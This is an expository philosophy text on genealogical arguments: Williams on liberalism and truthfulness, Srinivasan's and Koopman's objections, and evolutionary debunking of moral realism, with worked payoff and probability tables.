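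The contrast relies on what Williams called the absolute conception of the world, a description that depends as little as possible on the perspective of the person giving it. In principle, investigators with different senses and a different culture could arrive at the same description. But ethical concepts such as chastity belong to particular ways of life. Williams thought that members of a traditional society could know that someone was chaste, since they all accept the standards by which the word both describes and praises her. However, on Srinivasan's reading, he denied that people who recognise the contingency of their own outlook can have ethical knowledge.

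Williams did not think this made ethics inferior to physics. The absolute conception, if anyone could achieve it, would be of little use to people trying to understand their own lives, because that requires concepts from their own culture and history. He calls it scientism to assume that a description free of perspective must be the best kind. Someone who assumes this may still deny that such a description is possible. Williams compares such a person to an atheist who is really religious, because the atheist thinks that everything is permitted if there is no God. Queloz and Cueni compare the nihilist to the same atheist.

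### Why Williams rejects Rorty's irony

The American philosopher Richard Rorty, in *Contingency, Irony and Solidarity* (1989), also held that liberalism has no vindicatory history, and he recommended irony. As Williams describes him, the ironist is committed to liberalism when he acts in politics, but when he stands back to reflect, he sees himself as someone who merely happens to have this commitment.

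Williams objects that people cannot both act on a conviction and regard it as a curious fact about themselves. A woman who risks prison for a free press, for example, could see her belief in it that way only if she stopped taking either the risk or the reflection seriously.

Williams also argues that irony responds to a problem that does not exist. The ironist would have liked a vindicatory history and is disappointed not to have one. Williams asks why anyone should want one so much. People, he says, are not "unencumbered intelligences selecting in principle among all possible outlooks". The history that produced liberalism also produced the people who now hold it, so learning how they became liberals does not show them that liberalism is foreign to them. Williams thinks that people can argue within their outlook, reflect on it and study where it came from, and that the only difficulty is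 the ordinary one of thinking about two things at once.

This argument shows that an outlook can be truly ours, but not that it is a good one. The history that formed the duke also formed his belief in hierarchy, so he could use the same argument to reject irony about his rank. Williams does not claim otherwise. He thinks liberals have to defend equality with reasons from within their own outlook, and that these reasons may run out at some point. The belief that every human being deserves equal consideration may have nothing more basic to support it.

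Williams also does not think that people should simply accept the outlook they have. He expects it to be partly incoherent, and he traces some of liberalism's difficulties with autonomy to Enlightenment ideas of the individual that no longer fully make sense. History can help explain such difficulties even when it does not vindicate anything. Moran (2015), in *Williams, History, and ‘the Impurity of Philosophy’*, describes Williams as opposing both people who think that a scientific explanation of a practice can replace the participants' own understanding of it and people who protect a practice by treating it as self-sufficient.

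Van Ackeren and Queloz (2025), in *Doing History Philosophically and Philosophy Historically*, likewise stress that philosophy cannot ignore its history as science can. For example, some liberals claim to know by intuition that people are equal. Williams points out that this claim has implications for history. If people can perceive moral truths, the rise of liberalism should look at least partly like a discovery, and historians can ask whether it does.

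### Srinivasan's objection

Srinivasan agrees with Williams that philosophers should attend to history, but she thinks he gives science an easier test than ethics. The journal *Philosophy*, which published his lecture in 2000, accepted *Whistling a thin tune* (2026) in January 2026. In it, Srinivasan finds two versions of his test:

- **Weak:** there is *some* past or present rival such that its holders, and the holders of the current outlook, have reason within their own outlooks to see the change as an improvement.
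- **Strong:** this is true of *every* past or present rival.

Einstein's physics passes the weak version because Newton's followers had reason to accept it, but liberalism passes it too. Srinivasan's example is the change from a liberalism that supported empire to one that opposed it. Liberals who supported empire already believed in liberty, so they had a reason of their own to extend it to the people they ruled.

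Liberalism fails the strong version because the duke had no reason within his outlook to accept it. Science fails it too, since people who explained events by magic or divine purpose had no reason within their outlook to welcome modern physics, and creationists today have no such reason to accept modern biology. Srinivasan concludes that Williams compares liberalism with a distant rival and physics with a close relative. If he applied the same version to both, he would reach the same verdict on both.

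She finds a more consistent view in *On Certainty*, Ludwig Wittgenstein's notes from shortly before his death in 1951. Wittgenstein imagines a king who was brought up to believe that the world began with him. The king meets the English philosopher G. E. Moore, who claimed to know that the earth had existed long before his own birth. Wittgenstein doubts that Moore could prove this to the king, but thinks Moore might convert him by getting him to look at the world differently. He says that reasons eventually give way to persuasion. Although the king and Moore disagree about a plain matter of fact, they lack the shared standards that Williams found missing between liberals and their opponents.

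Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) suggests that even when two theories are closely related, competent scientists might disagree about whether the new one is an improvement. Kuhn argued that scientists share values such as consistency and simplicity but apply them differently, partly because of their personalities and experience.

Williams knew that sceptics about science appealed to its history, but he chose not to pursue their arguments. He warned them to be careful, quoting the historian Andrew Pickering's remark that the reality of quarks was the upshot of what particle physicists did. Williams objected that this would put the beginning of the universe in the 1970s. A history of physics does not explain why quarks exist, though it may explain why people believe in them.

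### What Williams could reply

Williams makes two qualifications in the lecture that answer part of Srinivasan's objection. He says that scientists have come to agree about what counts as an explanation "at least within the limits of science since the eighteenth century", so he does not claim that physics won an argument with magic. He also says that liberals and their opponents probably did not share an aim, "at least until late in the process". Srinivasan quotes this passage but stops just before those words, which allow for a stage at which the duke has come to think that governments exist to make people happy and could lose an argument about whether his privileges made them happy.

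These qualifications suggest that Williams meant to compare each outlook with what it actually replaced, and that he did not require every rival to agree in either case. If so, the strong version is probably not his. But Srinivasan can still object to the periods he chose. He starts the history of science after scientists had come to share standards of explanation, but starts the history of liberalism before liberals and their opponents shared an aim. If he had started with physics in 1500 and liberalism in 1850, the results might have been reversed. The test alone therefore does not show that science and ethics differ.

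To show that, Williams would need something like the argument of his 1985 book. Srinivasan quotes his remark there that magic involves ideas about causes, which overlap with scientific ones, so that outsiders can see it as false. A farmer who performs a ritual to bring rain cares about whether it rains, as a meteorologist does, so he has some reason of his own to be impressed by reliable forecasts. A duke who thinks that rank matters more than happiness has no such reason to be impressed by a happy republic. This difference is real, but it is one of degree. The farmer may value the ritual for other reasons or have an explanation for its failures, and the duke may want peace, which a republic might provide.

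### Whether the losing side has to agree

Srinivasan also asks why a vindication should have to satisfy the losing side. Almost two decades before anyone landed on the moon, Wittgenstein imagined people who believed that human beings sometimes travelled there. He said that we know they were wrong, however sure they were. Srinivasan connects this with externalism, the view that a belief's justification depends on whether it was formed in a reliable way, even if the believer cannot prove that it was. On this view, people brought up with a reliable outlook have been lucky, and they can know things that equally sincere people elsewhere do not.

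The reply is circular, since people must rely on their outlook to conclude that it is reliable. Srinivasan compares this to checking a watch against itself. But she thinks it matters whether people can use their outlook to explain why they hold it and others do not. A watch can't help its owner explain why other watches show a different time, whereas sociologists and psychologists can try to explain how science developed and why many people have rejected it. She finds this kind of circular reasoning more satisfying, but she admits that religious believers can use it too. For example, a Christian may say that the Holy Spirit gives Christians knowledge that others lack.

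Srinivasan says she wants to show how the externalist reply works, not to defend it. If the reply is right, a liberal may know that people are equal even though she could never convince the duke. But she cannot tell from the reply whether she is one of the lucky people. A history that passes Williams's test would at least give her something to say to an opponent.

Srinivasan adds that people can change their minds rationally without losing an argument, because they may need empathy or attentiveness to see other people as they really are. The duke might come to regard his servants as his equals after living among them. She would allow that he may have learned something, whereas Williams would say that he has acquired a different outlook and the best explanation of the change need not involve any truth about equality.

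## Williams's genealogy of truthfulness, 2002

In *Truth and Truthfulness*, Williams (2002) offered a vindicatory genealogy of truthfulness, the concern to find out the truth and tell it to other people. Two years earlier, he had denied that liberalism has a vindicatory history. Like Hume on property, he starts from ordinary needs and describes a practice that meets them. Truthfulness adds a complication, because it is useful only if people value it for more than its usefulness.

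### The problem Williams took from Nietzsche

Williams sees two tendencies in modern culture. People are eager not to be fooled, and many of them also doubt that there is any truth to find. The eagerness strengthens the doubt, as when a reader learns that one history of the United States after another was biased and concludes that no history is simply true. Williams replies that the evidence of bias is itself history, and has to be true to show anything. He calls people who dismiss truth "deniers", and Rorty is one of his main targets.

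Showing that the deniers are inconsistent does not explain why anyone should care about truth. In section 344 of *The Gay Science*, Nietzsche asked why people should refuse to deceive or be deceived. False beliefs are often useful, so usefulness cannot support an unconditional commitment to truth. He concluded that the commitment is moral, and traced it to the faith of Plato and the Christians that truth is divine. Someone who loses that faith seems to lose the reason for the commitment. Yet Williams points out that Nietzsche still called the service of truth "the hardest service" at the end of his working life.

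Williams tries to supply the missing reason without asking what truth is. He thinks the concept of truth is the same everywhere and has no history, because nobody can understand what it is to believe or assert something without it. He uses "the value of truth" to mean the value of wanting to know the truth, finding it out and telling it, since truth itself, he says, is a property of sentences and strictly speaking has no value. People have done these things in different ways at different times, and they could stop caring about them.

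### Pooling information

Williams's state of nature is a small society with a shared language but no writing or elaborate technology. Craig had asked how people on the ground would identify a man up a tree as a good informant, and Williams asks why the man would tell them the truth.

Everyone in this society sometimes has what Williams calls a purely positional advantage. A woman who was at the river this morning can tell the others about a flood they did not see, even if their eyesight is better than hers. On other matters she depends on them. They all do better by pooling what they know, so they divide the work of finding things out.

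The pool is useful only if contributors have two dispositions, Accuracy and Sincerity, which Williams capitalizes because he uses the words in a special sense. Accuracy is the disposition to take care to acquire true beliefs and to bring them to the pool in a reliable form. A scout who glances at the river and reports that it is safe to cross lacks Accuracy, though she believes what she says. Sincerity is the disposition to say what one actually believes. A hunter who has found prey and keeps quiet so that his own family can have it lacks Sincerity. Williams calls both dispositions virtues. He rejects the idea that Accuracy is merely a skill, because looking carefully takes effort and people have to resist believing what they would like to be true.

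Some honesty has to exist before people can pool information. Williams points out that children learn a language partly by hearing people use sentences when they are plainly true, such as "Mummy has just gone out of the room". The child can see that she has gone, so the speaker has no positional advantage and a lie would make no sense. Language learning therefore rules out a society in which people lie about everything, but parents who speak truthfully about the room could still lie to their neighbours about the deer.

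### Why usefulness is not enough

Williams gives no figures, but a small game shows the difficulty. Suppose two hunters, Ada and Ben, search different valleys and each finds a herd of deer. A hunter who learns where the other's herd is gains 3 units of meat, and the one who tells loses 1 because there is less left to hunt. Each must decide whether to report the herd or say the valley was empty, without knowing what the other will do. The table gives Ada's result first and Ben's second.

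| | Ben tells the truth | Ben lies |
|---|---|---|
| **Ada tells the truth** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Ada lies** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If both tell the truth, each gains 3 and loses 1, ending up with 2. But Ada does better by lying whatever Ben does. If he is honest, she gets 3 instead of 2, and if he lies, she gets 0 instead of −1. Ben is in the same position. If they care only about meat, both will lie and get nothing, though each would have done better if both had told the truth. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

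Ada already knows that she and Ben would do better if both were honest, but her own honesty benefits him and leaves her worse off, so explaining to her how useful honesty is would not help. Queloz (2018), in *Williams’s Pragmatic Genealogy and Self-Effacing Functionality*, stresses that Sincerity is useful mostly to other people, whereas Accuracy is also useful to the person who has it. The problem is therefore worse for Sincerity, though it can also arise for Accuracy, since a scout may be careless about a river that only other people have to cross.

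Suppose that Ada and Ben were raised to care about honesty for its own sake, and that each counts telling a lie as a loss of 2, whatever the lie brings in. If Ben is honest, lying is now worth 3 − 2 = 1 to Ada, and telling the truth is worth 2. If Ben lies, lying is worth −2 to her and telling the truth −1. She tells the truth in either case, and so does he, so each goes home with 2 units of meat. They get this benefit because they are what Williams calls "bloody-minded rather than benefit-minded", meaning that neither of them decided by looking at the benefit.

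Any loss greater than 1 would have the same effect, as long as it did not disappear whenever a lie became profitable. Queloz (2021), in the chapter *When Genealogy Is Called For*, makes this point about loyalty to a group. If people value loyalty only as a means, it does not change what they do when their interests agree with the group's, and they abandon it when their interests differ.

Ada cannot come to care about honesty by calculating how much meat it would bring her. If she could choose whether to become someone who minds lying, she would face much the same payoff table, since her new scruples would lower her payoff by 1 and benefit Ben, unless he could detect them and responded by being honest too. The community has to produce the attitude in its members, and Williams mentions encouragement, reward and shame as ways to do this.

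The game does not account for villagers meeting again. Suppose Ada expects ten more honest exchanges with Ben, each worth 2 to her, and knows that he will never deal with her again if he catches her lying. She would lose 20 if caught, so a lie that gains her 1 is worth telling only if the chance of being caught is less than one in twenty. Self-interest can therefore keep people honest much of the time. It is least reliable when nobody else can check what a person says, as is often true when that person has a positional advantage, and it also fails between strangers who will not meet again. Purely instrumental honesty is therefore possible but fragile. Queloz cites an interview in which Williams said that institutions can replace virtues, and a village that detected and punished every lie would have less need of Sincerity.

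### Two conditions for an intrinsic value

The argument so far shows that people need to treat truthfulness as valuable in itself. The philosopher Colin McGinn objected that this does nothing to show that it *is* valuable in itself, because a virtue's function can give it only instrumental value. Williams's answer, which Queloz sets out in detail, is that something is an intrinsic good if it meets two conditions:

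1. It is necessary, or nearly necessary, for basic human purposes and needs that people treat it as an intrinsic good.
2. They can coherently treat it as an intrinsic good.

Williams offers these as sufficient conditions, so there may be intrinsic goods that nobody needs to treat as intrinsically good. The words "nearly necessary" allow for cases in which self-interest would have kept people honest.

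To treat something coherently as an intrinsic good, people have to make sense of its value "from the inside", by connecting it with their emotions and with other things they value, as well as avoid contradiction. Ada will not come to value honesty merely by noticing that the village would benefit if she did. She also needs to think, perhaps, that lying is cowardly or that it treats Ben as a tool. The ancient Greeks understood truthfulness through ideas of honour and shame, and later societies have connected it with equality, self-respect and freedom from manipulation. G. E. Moore, by contrast, tested whether something was intrinsically good by asking whether it would still be good if it existed alone.

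Williams says that people who need to value truthfulness for its own sake, and can make sense of doing so, have constructed an intrinsic good, much as the people in Hume's story constructed property. This need not be a useful illusion, because a person under an illusion is wrong about something. A patient whose confidence helps him through an operation is still wrong if he is about to die. Williams asks what the corresponding mistake about truthfulness would be, since he sees nothing beyond these two conditions that could make it "really" an intrinsic good.

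This reply depends on a disputed view of value. A philosopher who thinks that some things are good independently of all human attitudes will say that there is something further, and that Williams has shown only why people would believe in it. Williams does not refute this philosopher, but he refuses to count the appeal to independent value as an explanation, because we learn nothing from it about why human beings care. After reading Williams, the philosopher has no reason to think less of truthfulness, but will want another argument for it.

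Another possible objection is that the conditions are too easy to meet. Members of a caste society may treat obedience to their superiors as good in itself and connect it with piety and honour, so they seem to satisfy the coherence requirement. Williams can answer that they do not need to treat obedience this way, since other societies manage without castes, whereas no society manages without truthfulness. His conclusion therefore rests on a factual claim about human needs, which historians and anthropologists can test by looking for exceptions.

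McGinn also suspected that Williams, one of utilitarianism's best-known critics, had become a utilitarian himself. Some utilitarians say that people should value honesty for its own sake because everyone will be better off if they do. Williams had objected that this view requires people to believe that honesty matters in itself when they act, and that it matters only as a means when they reflect. Queloz replies that Williams never says honesty matters only as a means. Ada can believe that honesty matters in itself and also that the village does well because its members believe this. She still tells Ben the truth because she would be ashamed to lie to him. The benefit to the village helps explain why people have such attitudes, but it need not be her reason for acting.

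She can therefore learn the whole story and keep her reasons. In 2002 Williams calls a genealogy vindicatory if people who accept it can still respect what it explains about as much as before, or more. By contrast, he says that Nietzsche explains morality by its supposed enemies, such as hatred and resentment, and that nobody could arrive at morality from such motives while admitting them, whereas Ada and Ben could admit everything. This matters especially for truthfulness, since a defence of it that worked only while people were deceived about their motives would defeat itself.

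Queloz says that the vindication gives people who are already disposed to be truthful a reason to remain so, but will not convert anyone. A committed liar may read the table as advice, like Hume's sensible knave, who keeps the rules of property only when doing so benefits him. The model also gives little reason to be honest with outsiders. Ada's village needs its members to be honest with each other, but it might do very well by deceiving the village across the river. Anyone who thinks that strangers are owed the truth has to find the reason among the other values connected to truthfulness.

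### What Williams changes in Nietzsche's method

Mordacci (2016) says in *From Analysis to Genealogy* that Williams took the idea of genealogy from Nietzsche but "heavily modified" it. Most obviously, Williams defends what he explains. He also starts from motives that nobody has to hide, such as the need for information, and he tells readers which parts are fiction. Nietzsche's masters and slaves belong to a history of some kind, but Williams finds it hard to say which kind. He also asks how *ressentiment*, which sounds like a process in one person's mind, could explain a change in the morality of a whole society.

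Williams sees one advantage in Nietzsche's approach. Morality in Nietzsche's sense began at some point in history, so readers can look at people who lived without it, such as the ancient Greeks, and ask what later societies gained and lost. Williams has no society without truthfulness to examine, so he has to imagine one.

Nietzsche asked whether it is useful to avoid deception on each occasion, and saw that often it is not. The game gives the same result, since Ada could always gain by lying. Williams asks instead whether a general attitude of truthfulness is useful. The village benefits when people do not decide case by case whether to lie, so the usefulness of the general attitude can help explain why people hold to the truth even when doing so is not useful.

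Williams's model of the village does not explain a commitment to truth whatever the consequences. The villagers need the truth about deer and rivers. Nietzsche was thinking of people who insist on the truth about God, morality and themselves even if it makes them miserable, and a village could survive without them. Williams accepts that his model is incomplete and uses history to explain the rest.

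### Where real history enters

The villagers also have no practical need to know whether the heroes in their oldest stories really lived. Williams thinks people once had an idea of truth about the past that was restricted in this way, which he calls a local conception. He argues that a different conception replaced it in Greece in the fifth century BC.

Williams's main example is Minos, the legendary king of Crete. Herodotus writes that Polycrates of Samos was the first Greek known to have set out to rule the sea, leaving aside Minos and anyone before him. He neither gives Minos a date nor says the stories about him are false. Thucydides, a generation later, treats Minos as an early ruler like any other, who built a navy and suppressed piracy to protect his revenue. On this newer conception, every past event has a definite place in a single order of time, so either Minos reigned a certain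 number of years before Polycrates or he never reigned, even if nobody can find out which.

Williams does not conclude that earlier storytellers were irrational. They had not been wrong about when Minos lived, because they had not asked the question. Once people understand the question, though, they cannot easily go back to ignoring it. Queloz notes that the state of nature gives nobody a reason to prefer the truth about the distant past to a myth. Williams finds a reason in liberalism, which both encourages and needs truthful history, although such history tends to discredit the flattering stories liberals tell about their own progress.

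In the eighteenth century, some writers turned Sincerity into an ideal of authenticity, or being true to oneself. In his *Confessions*, Jean-Jacques Rousseau assumed that if he looked honestly into himself and reported everything he found, readers would see a consistent character and understand him. Denis Diderot was less confident that everyone has such a character. The title character of his dialogue *Rameau's Nephew* says whatever he feels, but his feelings change from one moment to the next, so he has no settled self to be true to.

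Williams prefers Diderot's picture of the mind. He argues that people acquire steady beliefs partly because others rely on what they say. If Ben asks Ada whether the herd will move tonight, and will act on her answer, she has to separate what she thinks from what she hopes. Pooling information therefore helps to form the beliefs that people contribute. It does not follow that the villagers needed Rousseau's ideal of authenticity. Williams calls such developments contingent and even "gratuitous" in relation to the original model, so anyone defending the ideal has to give separate reasons for it.

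### Koopman's objection

In *Two uses of genealogy*, Koopman argues that Williams risks committing the genetic fallacy. He accepts that a practice's history can be relevant to whether it is justified, but denies that history alone can settle the matter. On his view, histories of truth-telling show at best why people thought truth valuable at some time. He suggests that the vindication of truthfulness comes instead from Williams's "armchair" argument about the state of nature, which Koopman regards as a thought experiment, not a genealogy.

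These two criticisms are in tension. If the state-of-nature argument provides the vindication, then Williams has not inferred a justification from the past. Like Craig, he denies that the state of nature is a period of prehistory, and he adds that it need not even be possible. The argument assumes that people need information they are not in a position to get and that they can gain by lying, both of which are still true. Queloz points out that the charge of inferring a justification from the past also fails on Fricker's reading of such stories, in which the earliest stage represents what is most basic in our present practice.

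Whether the argument deserves to be called a genealogy matters less. Williams defines the term broadly enough to include a way in which something "might be imagined to have come about". He thinks function alone cannot explain people's actual honesty, because the forms it takes depend on their culture and their motives go beyond its usefulness. He therefore tells a story instead of just listing functions, since a fictional village lets him consider the function separately without pretending that any real society was so simple. Still, Koopman is right that the argument depends on the needs and incentives, as Craig's does.

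Koopman also misreads Williams as having to place truth outside history to give it intrinsic value. Williams says that the concept of truth has no history, but he attributes the intrinsic value to human attitudes, which do have a history. A person can value honesty for its own sake only through ideas that their society has given them.

This also answers Rorty's puzzle, reported by Koopman, about how the philosophical half of the book connects to the historical half. Williams's account of intrinsic value has two requirements, and each half addresses one. The state of nature is meant to show that people need to value truthfulness for its own sake, and the history shows how particular societies have been able to make sense of doing so.

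Koopman prefers Michel Foucault's use of genealogy. He reads Foucault as writing histories of punishment and sexuality to show how certain problems arose and to make people examine them, without concluding that the practices were good or bad. Foucault said his point was that everything is dangerous, not that everything is bad. A history of authenticity in this style could show readers of Rousseau why they worry so much about being true to themselves. It would not explain why Ada should be honest with Ben, and Koopman does not claim that it would.

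## When the origin of a belief supports or undercuts it

Williams defended truthfulness by showing that people need it. A need cannot support a factual belief in the same way, since people may need to believe something false. A belief's origin supports or undercuts it depending on whether the process that produced the belief is truth-tracking, meaning that people are more likely to hold the belief if it is true.

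### Wiggins on having nothing else to think

The English philosopher David Wiggins described the most favourable history a belief can have. In what he calls a vindicatory explanation, people come to believe something because, once they understand the question, there is nothing else to think. Suppose thirty children add 7 and 5 and all write 12. They agree because they can count, and anyone who counts seven things and then five more without a slip will reach twelve. These facts explain the children's belief and also show that it is true. If they had all written 13, we would need a different explanation, perhaps that they copied a misprint from the answer book.

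Wiggins's use of "vindicatory" is narrower than Williams's, as Williams pointed out, because Wiggins requires the truth of the belief to be part of the explanation. Wiggins wanted to know whether moral beliefs can amount to knowledge. He held that anyone who thinks there are moral truths must expect at least some moral beliefs to have explanations like the children's.

Longworth (2021), in *Vindicating Reasons*, warns against expecting too much from genealogies. He borrows an example from the historian Eric Hobsbawm about a community in the Peruvian Andes that has disputed the ownership of some land since the late sixteenth century. In each generation, older men who could not read took boys up to the high pastures and showed them the boundaries. If the original claim was good and the men passed on what they knew, the community knows that the land is theirs. A historian who finds no deed has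 not shown that they are wrong, or even that they don't know, since she may lack the evidence. If she finds a deed, it may persuade a court, but the community learns little from it. Longworth concludes that a belief can be in good order even if no genealogist manages to vindicate it.

Longworth also denies that a person's reasons for a belief must be reasons she could have had before she formed it. A child may learn addition through drill and only later see why 7 and 5 have to make 12. The drill explains how she came to believe it, but her reason for believing it is one she could not have grasped beforehand. On Longworth's view, such reasons are the main support for a belief, and a history that uncovers them adds little. This seems right for people who can do the sum. But someone who cannot check the answer may have only other people's belief to go on, and then it matters a great deal how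 those people came to believe it.

### How much a belief counts as evidence

Suppose a newspaper receives 1,000 rumours, of which 100 are true, and no one can yet tell which. Each has a 10% chance of being true. Ruth, a reporter, believes 60 of the 100 true rumours (60%) and 180 of the 900 false ones (20%), so she is three times as likely to believe a rumour if it is true as if it is false. Of the 240 rumours she believes, 60 are true, so if her editor knows only that Ruth believes a certain rumour, he should give it a 25% chance of being true.

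Sam has the same record as Ruth and makes up his own mind. Among the true rumours, he is no more likely to believe the ones Ruth believes than the others, and the same is true of the false ones. So he believes 60% of the 60 true rumours she believes and 20% of the 180 false ones, which is 36 of each. A rumour they both believe is as likely to be true as false.

| Who believes the rumour | True rumours | False rumours | Chance that it is true |
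|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody consulted yet | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Ruth | 60 | 180 | 25% |
| Ruth and Sam, independently | 36 | 36 | 50% |
| Ruth, and Sam because Ruth told him | 60 | 180 | 25% |
| Tess, who believes 40% of rumours whether true or false | 40 | 360 | 10% |

The calculation is simpler in odds:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the belief if the claim is true ÷ chance of the belief if it is false)

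The odds that the rumour is true start at 1 to 9. Ruth's belief multiplies them by 3, giving 1 to 3, and Sam's multiplies them by 3 again, giving 1 to 1. But if Sam believes whatever Ruth tells him, their beliefs share a source that counts only once, so the odds stay at 1 to 3. Tess's belief multiplies the odds by 1, so the editor learns nothing from it.

These figures show that a genealogy that traces a belief to a cause unrelated to its truth undercuts the belief without refuting it. If an editor relying on Ruth and Sam discovers that Sam got the story from Ruth, his confidence should fall from 50% back to 25%. If he then finds that Ruth believed the rumour for a reason unrelated to its truth, such as a grudge against the person it concerned, his confidence should fall back to 10%. It should not fall below 10%, because he has found no evidence against the rumour. For that, he would have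 to learn that Ruth was *more likely* to believe it if it was false, perhaps because her source was paid to mislead her. And if documents had already made the rumour 90% likely, learning about Ruth's grudge would leave it at 90%. Ratcliffe quotes the philosopher Hanno Sauer's remark that such genealogical arguments mostly move the burden of proof around.

### The evolutionary argument against moral knowledge

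In *The Evolution of Morality* (2006), the philosopher Richard Joyce argues that moral beliefs have an origin of this kind. He imagines one pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost at Waterloo and another that makes them believe he won. You have always believed he lost, but then you learn that somebody once slipped you the first pill. Your belief is true, and the pill is no evidence against it, but Joyce says you should now regard it as doubtful. He thinks natural selection gave people moral beliefs in a similar way, because the beliefs were useful to our ancestors whether or not they were true. On Kail's reading, Nietzsche argues much the same about beliefs that console the weak.

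In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) argues against realists, who hold that some things are valuable independently of anyone's attitudes, including the attitudes people would have after reflection. She first claims that natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. People in very different cultures judge that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that a favour is a reason to do one in return. Creatures inclined to attack their own young would have left few descendants. Street thinks our ancestors inherited simpler tendencies rather than moral judgements as such, and that these tendencies shaped the judgements people later made. One example is a pull towards helping those who had helped them, which chimpanzees also seem to feel. If we had evolved more like lions, whose males often kill cubs fathered by others, she expects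 our considered moral views would have differed too.

Street then asks realists how this influence is related to the moral truth. If they say it is unrelated, people's moral beliefs could be true only by luck, just as a boat steered by the wind and tides could reach Bermuda only by luck. Realists may reply that people have corrected their values by reasoning. Street answers that people can only test some of their values against others, so if natural selection has distorted all of them, they have nothing sound to test with.

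Realists may instead say that evolution led us towards moral truths, because ancestors who could recognise them were more likely to survive and reproduce. Street thinks this is a poor scientific explanation. Believing that one should return favours leads people to return them, which helps them survive whether or not the belief is true. She compares such beliefs to the reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot surface. Her explanation is simpler because it does not mention moral truths. Truth does matter to survival for beliefs about bears and cliffs, since someone who is wrong about where a cliff is may fall off it.

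Street gives up realism rather than concluding that people should doubt all their moral judgements. If what is valuable depends on what people would value after reflection, then natural selection helped to shape both people's values and what is valuable, and it is no longer surprising that they match. So the argument threatens moral knowledge only for those who remain realists. Street also says that her evolutionary claims are speculative and that her argument depends on their being roughly right. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* examines these claims, which philosophers had studied much less than the argument's claims about justification.

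### Whether the argument shows that people are probably wrong

Street says that if realism is true and natural selection is unrelated to moral truth, most of our value judgements are probably false. The example of the rumours shows that this does not follow, because a cause unrelated to whether a belief is true does not change the chance that it is true. Street needs that chance to be low to begin with, and she infers that it is from the huge number of value systems that people could have had. Vavova (2014), in *Evolutionary Debunking of Moral Realism*, points out that this step has nothing to do with evolution. It would also count against beliefs of every other kind, since there are many possible sets of beliefs about any subject.

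Vavova thinks a better debunker would resemble an optometrist. An optometrist whose tests suggest that you confuse blue with green has given you evidence that you are wrong about the colour of a wall, whereas a sceptic who says that all your senses might be deceiving you has done no tests. To give similar evidence about morality, the debunker has to show that the beliefs that help people reproduce differ from the true ones. Vavova argues that nobody can tell whether natural selection pushed people towards the moral truth or away from it without assuming something about morality. People suspect that it has misled them because they already think that morality is about more than having descendants.

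If the debunker does allow some moral assumptions, realists can use them too. David Enoch, whose reply Vavova discusses, assumes that survival is generally good. On that assumption, natural selection led people to a true belief by making them value survival, even though truth played no part in the process. In the terms used for Ruth, this is a reason to think that people's moral beliefs do better than Tess's. Sinclair (2018), in *Belief pills and the possibility of moral epistemology*, argues that some assumptions of this kind are reasonable. A debunker has to show that they are unreasonable, but without an argument so strong that the evolutionary story becomes unnecessary.

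But Vavova asks more of the debunker than Joyce's example requires. Someone who learns about the pill loses her reason for thinking that Napoleon lost, though she gains no evidence that he won. She can see this without assuming anything about the battle. The example also doesn't lead to doubt about everything, since most beliefs do not come from pills. A debunker who claims only to remove support for moral beliefs therefore does not need to assume that they are probably false. He still has to show that natural selection was their only support, and a realist who trusts moral reasoning will deny that.

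### Srinivasan's two objections

Srinivasan doubts that arguments of this sort can show anyone lacks knowledge. She thinks the best version uses a safety principle, under which a person knows something only if her method could not easily have led her to a false belief. Wishful thinking fails this test even when the wish comes true. Moral beliefs seem to fail it too, because people with other upbringings came to believe the opposite.

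Srinivasan's first objection is that the two sides will not agree on what the method is. A critic tells her that she is a feminist only because of a left-wing education, and that believing whatever one's education teaches is unsafe. She replies that she instead reflected on women's experiences, including her own, with help from feminist theory, and she thinks patriarchal beliefs come from a worse method. The critic answers that she is assuming feminism is true. But he has to assume that her beliefs are not knowledge to group her method with everyone else's. Srinivasan sees no neutral way to decide between the two descriptions.

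The same difficulty affects the arithmetic. Ruth's belief triples the odds if we count all her rumours, but if she has good contacts in the police, it might multiply them by ten for rumours about crime. The newspaper can find out which grouping is more useful, because it eventually learns which rumours were true. But nobody can check a person's moral beliefs without relying on other moral beliefs. Srinivasan's objection is therefore much stronger against genealogies of morality than against genealogies of beliefs we can check later.

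Her second objection is that the argument undermines its own premises. She says philosophers are much more likely to accept the safety principle if they trained recently at Oxford. If an accidental education undermines moral beliefs, it should also undermine belief in the principle. Srinivasan (2015), in *The Archimedean Urge*, finds the same problem in other versions of the argument. One version holds that people do not know something if they would have believed it even if it were false. By that test, nobody knows she is not a brain in a vat with artificial experiences, since a brain in a vat would also believe it had a body. The test is also culturally contingent if a study she cites is right that Westerners are more likely than South Asians to accept arguments about brains in vats.

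A debunker can reply that he never objected to accidents as such. Srinivasan says that she knows Paris is the capital of France, although she believes it only because somebody taught her. Perhaps an Oxford training is likewise a good way to learn about knowledge. But a moral believer can say the same of a moral upbringing, so the debunker would have to explain why one education tracks the truth and the other does not. He has a better reply in cases where people discover a fault in their thinking as a whole. Someone who learns that she has taken a drug that impairs all her reasoning has cause for doubt, even though she has to use her reasoning to see it. Srinivasan allows that an argument can undermine itself and still have a true conclusion. She also thinks such an argument may trouble people who accept its premises, since it may show that their standards are incoherent.

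### Genealogical luck

Srinivasan calls the fear that the causes of our beliefs will discredit them "genealogical anxiety". She thinks a critic can make people see what they are committed to even if he cannot prove that they lack knowledge. As in the externalist reply to Williams, anyone who thinks she knows a moral truth that people raised differently miss must believe that she was lucky in her upbringing. Srinivasan calls this good genealogical luck.

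In some cases this is easy to believe. The English clergyman William Paley, who died four years before Charles Darwin was born, thought an intelligent designer had made living things. People now know better, and they were lucky to be born after Darwin. They can be fairly confident that Paley would have changed his mind if he had seen Darwin's evidence.

Srinivasan has no such confidence about a sincere Catholic theologian who thinks homosexuality is wrong. He may have considered the same arguments as carefully as she has. If she argued that she is the lucky one, her argument would be circular, and he could argue in the same way. She thinks people can still be justified in believing they are lucky, and she says she knows she is lucky to be a feminist. She admits this will not help anyone who has already lost confidence, because a person cannot use a belief she has given up to show that she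 was lucky to have it. She also notes that people have used such claims to justify dominating others, but it seems different to her when Black women say that their subjugation lets them see things about society that others miss.

Vavova had criticised an earlier appeal to luck by the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. He suggested that people could count it as luck if their moral judgements match the moral truth. She compares him to a man who accepts that he is colour-blind but says that luckily he got the colour right this time. Without an independent check, such as a set of labelled colour cards, the man is relying on the same judgement that the test called into question.

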